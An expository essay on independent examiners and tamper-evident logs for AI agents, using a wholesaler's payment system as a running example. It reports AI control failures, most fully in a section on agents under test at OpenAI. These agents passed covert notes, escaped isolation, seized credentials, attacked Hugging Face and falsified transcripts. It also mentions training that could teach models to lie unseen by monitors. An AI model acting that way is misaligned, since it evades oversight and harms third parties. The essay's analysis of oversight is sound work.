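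The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes assessments that examine how a developer carried out its own tests from assessments that apply independent methods. An examiner who only reviews the developer's tests can find careless work, but is limited to what the developer chose to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes external testing in which outside teams bring their own methods. At the wholesaler, an examiner who reran the firm's three checkers would mostly repeat the checkers' mistakes.

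A right to block publication can do harm even if nobody uses it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic safety report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But outsiders can't count the reviews that a veto suppresses, because those reviews are never published.

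### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these terms comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

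The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant couldn't withhold it.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants, about a fifth, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
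4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors under it reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which is where auditors would put invented readings to make them look plausible.

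Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's problem was probably not just dishonest or incompetent auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on a measure that combined several pollutants, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The auditors had no power to make them do this. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report, and without a regulator, more accurate readings might not have reduced pollution.

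Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes largely as a package, so a designer who can adopt only one can't learn from the experiment which to choose. For example, random assignment without back-checks might give lazy auditors no reason to improve.

#### What carries over to AI

The result about incentives probably carries over well to AI. An AI evaluator who wants repeat business is in much the same position as a Gujarati auditor, and a fixed fee from a central fund would work for either. Back-checks also carry over, as long as a second examiner can repeat the first one's work.

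That condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. An engineer can settle a dispute about a chimney's emissions by measuring them with a probe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Two honest examiners could read the same records and disagree, and a back-check wouldn't show which was wrong.

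The wholesaler's case is closer to the chimney's, because an examiner can check whether the bank sent €18,400 to the supplier's real account. Suppose the bank made independent examination a condition of the wholesaler's credit. A trade association could keep a list of qualified examiners, draw one by lot each year and pay a fixed fee from members' contributions. The examiner would get the transfer list directly from the bank, and nobody could dismiss the examiner early without the bank's agreement. A second examiner would repeat the checks for a random fifth of the monthly reports. A single false report would have an 80% chance of not being rechecked, but an examiner who falsified all twelve would have only about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none would be rechecked.

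Like the regulator in Gujarat, the bank matters in this design because it can act on the report, in its case by withdrawing credit.

### An oversight failure at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. They shared access to Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages.

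Read as a record of who noticed what, OpenAI's account looks like this:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
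| 4–7 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | After another alert, responders found the break-in, took the service offline and blocked the known flaws. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Found a new way to leave notes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the attack |
| 16–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got an alert on 19 July and connected the two on 20 July |

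OpenAI's monitoring had worked several times before the attack began. On 27 June, responders understood that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and most of the trouble seems to have come between the alert and the decision. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know the message board existed or see why it mattered, even after the repairs of early July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

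Better sensors would not have fixed that, but an outside examiner might have helped if they could see the alert of 27 June, ask why the run was continuing and take the answer to someone senior. They would need access to incident records and staff, which a tester of finished models doesn't have.

Luck also played a large part in the discovery. The 19 July alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity was not part of the chain that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, the company might have taken longer to investigate.

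Hugging Face's independent records then settled the matter. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. By then, nine days had passed since an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The bank's own record of transfers serves the same purpose for the wholesaler.

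OpenAI notes that the models ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure their full ability. This is a fair point about the risk to customers, but it does little to excuse the people responsible for containing the test, who knew the safeguards were off.

#### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI brought in several outside parties, including the security company CrowdStrike, which it describes as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep findings legally privileged. In a 29 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) also said that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the models had behaved.

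OpenAI set the scope of that assessment, asking METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, but the window left out the notes in May, the decision of 27 June, the first repairs and the eventual detection. The investigators could study the agents' actions in great detail but could learn much less about what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI writes that it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately, so the company itself is examining the part of the story most awkward for it.

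In their published investigation, METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take one person about seven months of full-time work, so the investigators relied on AI models for much of the analysis. Their findings therefore depend partly on how well the models read logs, and Hall and Thompson's results suggest that the models are most likely to miss subtle cases.

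OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and its rate limits constrained how much analysis the investigators could run. The investigators could not tell from the transcripts whether there were others they never received. This doesn't suggest that OpenAI withheld anything, since a company hiding evidence would probably have held back the material behind METR and Redwood's embarrassing findings. Still, OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the evidence, and a less willing operator could have used the same powers to get a much milder report.

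### Putting examiners inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the embedded work, but the facts support it. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have had a pre-release test. OpenAI also trained it while agents were already using the first message board, which a tester of the finished model would have no reason to know.

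Apollo gives two further reasons. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

#### The pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal in full.

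The practical negotiations were harder. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The difficulty was partly genuine, because information that a company regards as a trade secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

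#### What METR proposed

METR's own terms, published on 14 October, include private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any access limits or redactions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three assessments. One covers control, here meaning whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Another covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

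The alignment assessment is the most unusual. METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and find out whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. Suppose a company's monitors flag a model for lying about its work, and the company trains the model until the flags stop. The model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to lie in ways that the monitors don't flag. Someone who tests only the final version would see the same clean record in both cases. To have a chance of telling them apart, an examiner would have to look at earlier versions, the training data and the original incidents.

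The wholesaler has a similar problem because its staff keep only the approved agent instructions. An examiner there should ask for the discarded instructions and the objections that led to each change.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier, broader exercise with four developers. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public one. The new proposal would give companies less say over publication.

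#### What had happened by December 2026

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

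Anthropic gives other evaluators less. It is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. A newsletter post by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

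- Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against the company, including that training didn't encourage this and that models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
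- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares what some of these examiners can see and publish:

| Arrangement | What the examiner can see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August report, on the older terms | The internal report | Anything, through a veto that Anthropic didn't use |
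| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what in-house risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Confidential details, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
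| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Altman had promised employee-like access, and thezvi argues convincingly that these agreements fall short of it. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

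Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This term would matter a great deal in a case like July's, because the reasons for letting the run continue on 27 June might exist mainly in the memories of the people on call, and an examiner could learn those reasons but be unable to report them.

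Three former OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation called the terms unacceptable. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi points out that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage remaining staff from speaking freely to evaluators.

By the start of December, the access was real but had led to little public reporting. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, the first of which was done under the older, weaker terms. It also published its three-week review with Redwood of OpenAI's internal monitoring. None of the titles on its list up to 5 November describes an assessment by the embedded team. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run until about March 2027.

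### What the rules require

Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily and can presumably leave them. A law could make such arrangements mandatory, but existing rules differ considerably in how much they require.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to report serious incidents. The company doesn't have to hire an outside auditor. Under Article 92, however, the European Commission can run its own evaluation to determine whether the company complies, if the company's documents don't settle that, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint experts to do this, but they must be independent of AI providers. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and Article 101 lets it fine a company that refuses.

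The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. In principle, an examination under Article 92 comes close to Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade, since a third party appoints the examiner and the access is enforceable. But the Commission may rarely use the power, so a company can go years without an examination.

A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

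Two California bills proposed different ways to oversee AI auditors. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and withdraw the designation if an organisation lost its independence from the industry. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027, and would give the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Such a register is useful, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to undergo an audit or determine who pays for one.

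The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is legally the weakest of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives no right of access to an evaluator whom a signatory shuts out. The accord may still matter politically, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling it.

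The wholesaler wouldn't get an examiner under any of these rules, because it uses AI models but doesn't develop them. An examiner's rights would have to come from the wholesaler's contracts with the bank, the suppliers or an insurer, and those contracts need to specify what happens if the wholesaler refuses access.

### Objections to outside examiners

Operators can reasonably keep some things from outsiders, since an evaluator who learns how one company builds its models may work for a rival next year. Anthropic withholds model architecture for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Redactions that the evaluator can publicly dispute don't help if the evaluator never saw the material, but otherwise they seem a good compromise, because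 readers at least learn that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it matters.

The wholesaler's secrets are mostly prices and customer details. Its log makes them easier to protect, because the examiner can draw entries at random and ask for their inclusion proofs without needing to see the rest.

Every outsider with access also gives intruders another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic, removes much of this risk but lets the company observe what they do. An examiner at the wholesaler needs only read access and should have no credential that can release a payment, change a checker or sign a tree head. Someone who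 stole the examiner's password could then read records but not change them.

The cost of outside examiners is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for anyone else. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so donors are in effect paying to examine some very rich companies. That keeps METR from depending on those companies for money, but donations couldn't support examiners for thousands of ordinary firms. The wholesaler can keep the bill down by having the examiner check only a sample of transfers. Checking 300 a month against the bank's list would take five hours at a minute each, plus time for any that don't match.

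Expertise is harder to obtain. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other evaluators recur too. If a handful of organisations examine every developer, the whole industry shares the blind spots in their methods, much as the wholesaler's checkers share those of their common base model. With only four or five evaluators, assigning them at random wouldn't achieve much. Cotra's more basic objection is that training more auditors doesn't help if nobody knows what they should measure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by having developers state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This gives evaluators something definite to test, but the developer still needs to have made the right claims. Cotra would rather have companies publish the underlying evidence so that many people can argue about it, which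 seems the better long-term plan for questions this unsettled.

Capture is the objection that the Gujarat case illustrates most vividly. Gyges argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The point about authority is plainly right, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, can't stay when the company it examines wants it gone. Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, but this difference is a large flaw in it.

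METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. Refusing payment doesn't remove the influence of friendship, or of an evaluator's wish to keep access that few others have. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports criticism that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient.

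A client can also try to buy its evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor, and Goodfire turned the offer down. That speaks well of Goodfire, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a strong reason to please the client.

The usual proposals are disclosure, publication rights and several evaluators with different backers. These help, and changing examiners on a fixed schedule may help too, but the client still controls the appointment. The Gujarat auditors were professionals with licences to lose, and they still reported what their clients wanted. Their reports changed partly because someone else began appointing and paying them. The wholesaler could use the trade association's lottery to appoint examiners. The AI companies would need a government, or a body that they fund but do not control, to do it, and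 in December 2026 they were still choosing their own examiners.

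## What the arrangement still takes on trust

The wholesaler's examiner compares the log with the bank's list of transfers. If the firm has a second account at another bank and doesn't log payments from it, the comparison will still show no discrepancy. The design therefore relies on the firm having no such account, which is an external assumption because the design itself cannot establish it. Every arrangement has external assumptions, and people who rely on the log need to know what they are.

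### Drawing up the list

The designer starts with the claims that the arrangement makes, such as "nobody has changed the log since Tuesday", and asks three questions about each:

1. What would have to be true outside the arrangement?
2. Which named person or organisation vouches for that?
3. What would a reader see if it were false?

To check Tuesday's log, the reader needs the witnesses' real keys. The witnesses can vouch for the keys if they handed them over directly. If the administrator supplied false keys instead, the signatures would still look valid to the reader. The third question, what the reader would see if the assumption were false, is probably the most useful, because an assumption that fails with an error message does much less damage than one that fails silently.

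Designers' statements about what their systems don't cover are a good place to look for assumptions. Metere, for example, excludes both physical attacks on the device that holds a machine's keys and jobs that an agent starts outside the tool his software controls. He also leaves four checks to the customer, including recomputing every result from the program's own output instead of accepting the agent's report. A customer who didn't read about these checks would be relying on four assumptions without knowing it.

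Seven assumptions matter most for an arrangement like the wholesaler's.

### Actions that never reach the log

A log is complete only if every action passes through the route that records it. Kekatos and colleagues note that it would take an independent witness to detect a robot that under-reports its own activity.

Commercial logs have had such gaps. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant could read a file and return information from it without the audit log showing this. According to heise's *AI assistant*, the log received an empty entry, so counting entries would not have revealed the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* reports that Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August 2025, about six weeks after its discovery, and chose not to notify customers. Some customers may therefore have incomplete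 logs without knowing it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated, and that some activity was missing from the data altogether.

Numbering the entries in a log reveals when one is missing from the middle, but not when the last one is missing, because no later number follows it. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each robot regularly send a summary containing the highest number it has used. In their simulation, the summary took up 24 of the 364 bytes each robot sent per reporting period. Without it, the monitor wrongly reported that all was well in 25 of 72 verdicts. With it, the monitor never made this mistake, though it returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 verdicts.

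This test finds entries that somebody created but that are now missing from the log. To find actions that nobody recorded, the wholesaler needs someone else's records. For transfers, a short program can compare the bank's full list with the log every day. Figuera suggests that a few selected services other than the bank send signed messages at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent calls them, so that missing messages would point to suppression. He hasn't built this, and concedes that the operator could block the messages.

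These tests cover only actions that leave a record with an outside party the examiner knows about. If an agent emailed the wholesaler's price list to a competitor from an unknown address, the log, the bank's list and the receipts would all look normal.

### Keys that arrive with the evidence

Anyone can generate a key pair, invent a year of log entries, sign them, and send the result with the key for checking it, and every signature will verify. Under the IETF draft, a check is anchored only if at least one key reached the reader through a channel independent of the record. Otherwise, the software must not give a better verdict than "unanchored", which means that the record is internally consistent, as a careful forgery would be. A reader who has the log server's real key but no witness's key can get the verdict "consistent-unwitnessed". In that case, the record comes from the right server,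 but the reader has no independent evidence of when the server made the entries.

Other designs have the same weakness. *AEX* (2026) describes a protocol for signing the requests and responses between users and hosted language models. According to the paper, a reader who trusts the wrong issuer learns only that this issuer signed. Figuera's receipts depend on a file that lists each service's key, and one operator signs the file. That operator could put its own key next to the bank's name. Figuera describes the file as a stopgap.

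The IETF draft's own verifier had this flaw. Two outside reviewers each found a signature that it checked with a key from the record under test. Its developers then found the same fault in its check of the signature on the whole exported record. The fault affected the default command in the documentation, so people who followed the instructions could get a pass on an invented record.

The verifier had also accepted forged proofs for very large logs because of an arithmetic error. To check a proof, it repeatedly halves the number of entries in the log. In some programming languages, one quick way of halving keeps only the last 32 bits of a number, so the verifier treated a claimed 4,294,967,297 entries as a tiny log and stopped before checking that the new log contained the old one.

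The draft now requires a verifier to show which key it used to check each signature. A reader can test this by giving the verifier a forged record that contains its own key. The verifier should report that record as "unanchored". Bad records for such tests have been published. A harder goal for version 0.1 of the specification is for two independent teams to each build a verifier from the text alone and get identical verdicts on a fixed set of records. Nobody has done this yet, so readers mostly depend on one program, and a fault in it affects all of them.

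The bank has to check for itself that the person who handed over a key was from the witness organisation, because even a perfect verifier can't establish this.

### Two names, one owner

The IETF draft calls witness independence "the system's security parameter" but gives no way to test it. If the wholesaler's owner also secretly owned one of the three outside organisations, the firm would have the three signatures it needs for a rewritten log. Only a reader who looked for the other witnesses' refusals would notice.

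Companies sometimes hide their connections to each other. In 2015 the certificate authority WoSign bought another authority, StartCom, without disclosing it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uncovered the purchase in 2016 and stopped trusting new certificates from both, partly because of the concealment.

Cryptography can't reveal whether one person holds two keys. A private key is a random number that contains no information about the person who generated it. Any test for shared ownership could examine only the messages it received. One person could run two copies of the software, one with each key, and send exactly the messages that two people would have sent. A test that passed two people would therefore pass that person too.

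Adding a certificate to each key only moves the problem to the certificate's issuer, who must have checked something other than keys, such as a passport. Even then, two passports show only that there are two people, and one may be the other's employee.

Any evidence of independence therefore has to come from outside the mathematics:

| Substitute | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
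| Legal identity | Two people or two registered companies exist | One person can register both companies |
| Ownership disclosure | Who the companies say their owners are | An owner can use a nominee, and loans or friendships may not appear |
| Contract | A promise of independence, with a penalty for breaking it | Someone has to discover the breach before they can enforce the penalty |
| Physical inspection | The machines are in different places, under different staff | It covers one day, and doesn't reveal who instructs the staff |
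| Reputation | A party has something to lose | A new witness has none, and a well-known one may think it won't be caught |

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two of these substitutes in use for computers. Intel lets a machine's owner disclose ownership by signing a certificate that names the machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of where machines are. The register relies on measures such as physical inspection by members, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this costly, but it doesn't depend on one owner's word.

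The wholesaler could reasonably require ownership declarations in the witnesses' contracts, and the bank could check them against company registers. The bank can also look for shared directors, addresses or internet providers, and for witnesses that go offline in the same minute. Such a search can reveal a connection, but finding none doesn't prove that the witnesses are independent.

### At least one honest recipient

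Figuera's receipts work only if at least one of the services an agent calls is honest and uncompromised at the time. He acknowledges that if all of them collude with the operator, the owner can't detect what they invent. He expects protection to improve with the number of independent services, since a real action that involves several should leave a receipt from each. But when the wholesaler pays an invoice, only one bank sends the money. A dishonest bank employee could issue a receipt showing that €18,400 went to the supplier and send the money elsewhere.

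Services don't yet issue these receipts, so there is no record of how often they would collude. The closest warning comes from Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported readings that suited the plants even though the auditors were separate businesses.

The examiner can check the bank's records by asking suppliers what they received. The suppliers' contact details should come from a public register, since the wholesaler could have changed its own file. If 59 randomly chosen payments all match the suppliers' replies, that supports a false-receipt rate below 5%, by the same calculation as for planted cases. This check doesn't work if the owner also controls the supplier, because the supplier will then confirm a sham payment.

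### Hardware that signs for its software

An outsider can't tell from the log which programs produced any three approvals it contains. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this. A processor computes a hash of the software loaded on it and signs the hash with a protected key. The chip maker certifies the key, so an outsider can check that the hash matches that of the approved checker.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this with checkers on Amazon's cloud in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They altered the checker's code, the attestation or the agent's response in 210 trials, and verification detected every change. The protected version took about a third longer on average.

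The attestation is good evidence that the attested code ran, but not that it made the right decision. One of the checkers caught only 54% of the unsafe content in testing. The setup also relied on Amazon to measure the code correctly. Both the checkers and the agent used language models over outside connections. The attestation can show which service the code called, but the reader still has to trust that service to run the promised model. The wholesaler would have the same problem with its rented models.

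*TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestations, assumes that nobody can manipulate the hardware into signing false claims. In 2025, however, researchers demonstrated practical attacks that defeat current protections when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Sakurai, who works for a company in this field, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. He proposes that the organisation managing a machine certify its processor, so that outsiders can tell whether the machine is in a guarded building.

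That helps against a stranger with a machine at home, but not if an outsider distrusts the wholesaler, which has the key to its own server room. Moving the checkers to a large cloud provider would keep the wholesaler away from the hardware, but outsiders would then have to trust the provider's guards and the chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that the technical design can't rule out a chip maker helping a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake machine. This risk is remote for a wholesaler, but perhaps not for a defence ministry.

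Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, concludes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". He linked an agent's record to a signed measurement of the machine that produced it. His software detected a changed model measurement and a reused attestation, and rejected a forged outcome. However, he used emulated hardware and a stand-in for the model, so his tests cover the linking method but not the security of real chips. He also warns that some deployments don't measure the model, so someone could replace it without changing the attestation.

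### A valid payment that nobody should have requested

Zanolini assumes that the original request is legitimate. His checkers test whether an action matches the request and the evidence, so they pass a correctly formed action even if it should never have been requested. He therefore excludes attacks made through hacked requesters, deceived employees or insiders.

In early 2024, deepfakes of colleagues on a video call deceived an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about HK$200 million. Metere reports a similar but harmless problem from one of his experiments, in which a permitted job could compute the wrong thing without breaking any rule.

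Suppose a manager at the wholesaler orders €9,000 of market research from a cousin's company, which never does the work. The order is genuine, the invoice matches it, and the money goes to the account on the invoice. All three checkers follow their rules and approve, and the log is accurate.

For goods, the warehouse's delivery note is evidence that the manager doesn't control. For services, the examiner could choose 20 invoices a month, ask to see the work, and speak to someone who used it, other than the person who requested it. The firm can test whether its staff can be deceived by sending an urgent request in the owner's name and recording whether anyone calls the owner on a known number. These checks don't help much when the request really does come from the owner. The owner is entitled to order market research, and a report copied from the internet may satisfy an examiner.

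### Someone outside who reads the alarm

A log server can refuse to add an entry. According to the IETF draft, this "cannot be prevented, only made evident", which helps only if somebody is checking. Cloudflare missed the unauthorised certificates for its address 1.1.1.1 and, according to Red Hot Cyber, did not regularly check the public logs. Three of the certificates were still valid when Zhang (2025) alerted browser developers in *Incident Report*.

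The issuer, Fina, said that it had destroyed the private keys. Even after reading the alarm, Cloudflare couldn't verify this, so it had to assume that someone else still had one.

The wholesaler can run a drill by setting up a separate test log. An outside witness publishes a refusal for that log, and the examiner times how long the bank takes to call. The test log has to be separate because a refusal on the real log would make every verifier report it as "diverged". A few drills, some at weekends, would show whether anyone is reading what the witness publishes, but not whether the bank would suspend credit to a profitable customer, because nobody can rehearse that convincingly.

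### The wholesaler's list

Suppose the wholesaler has made the earlier changes. Several people now share the administrator's powers, and one of the five key holders is an outsider. Outside organisations run three of the five witnesses, and all five exchange tree heads. A rule engine and two different models each check a separate source of evidence. The bank releases money only for logged payments with three countersignatures, and a trade association picks the examiner by lot. The wholesaler has also done the tests described above, but it still runs the checking software on its own servers, without hardware attestation.

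| Assumption | Mark | Basis | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through the logged route | Tested for transfers from this bank; otherwise unsupported | Daily comparison with the bank's list | The log shows everything the agents did |
| Readers got their keys from elsewhere | Tested | The bank collected each key in person, and a forged record came back "unanchored" | This is the real log, and nobody has rewritten it |
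| Witnesses have different owners | Vouched for by the three outside organisations | Signed declarations, which the bank compared with company registers | The firm can't get three signatures on a rewritten log by itself |
| At least one receiving service is honest | Vouched for by the bank | Its transfer records, with a sample of suppliers' replies | The money went where the log says |
| The hardware reports its software truthfully | Unsupported | The firm owns the servers and uses no attestation | The approved checkers judged every payment |
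| The original request was legitimate | Tested for goods; unsupported for services | Delivery notes from the warehouse | The firm owed every payment |
| Someone outside reads alarms and can act | Reading tested; action vouched for by the bank | Drills, and a contract that lets the bank suspend credit | A discovered fraud will stop |

"Tested" here means someone looked for a failure in a way that could have found one, not that the assumption is certain to hold.

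A failure in the hardware row could defeat the most safeguards. If the firm replaced its checkers with a program that approved everything, the log would contain three approvals for each payment, the witnesses would countersign them, and the bank would release the money. Varied models and separate evidence sources would then give no protection. The outside tester's planted invoices might expose the substitution, unless the administrator recognised them and ran the real checkers on them.

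If agents also act outside the log, the firm can claim completeness only for transfers from one bank. If managers order services that nobody provides, the firm can still claim that it owed what it paid for goods, but not what it paid for services.

If all three unsupported assumptions are false but the parties who vouch for the other assumptions are right, an outsider could still trust that the log contains every transfer from that bank, that the firm couldn't have secretly rewritten it after the witnesses signed, and that the money went where the log says. That would be enough to settle the supplier's dispute over €18,400, but it would be much less useful to a tax inspector who wants to know whether the market research took place.

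The wholesaler could improve its mark in the hardware row to "vouched for by the provider, the chip maker and the model vendors" by moving its checkers to attested machines at a cloud provider. The wholesaler could also narrow the gap in logging by having an outside network company restrict which addresses the agents can reach and keep its own record of their connections. For service payments, a person would still need to ask about the work.

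Each mark also needs a date and a named person who must renew it, because the facts behind it can change even when the software doesn't. For example, an outside witness could be sold the week after it signs its ownership declaration. Its contract should require it to tell the bank before a sale, and the firm should mark the witness's independence as unsupported until the bank has checked the new owner.
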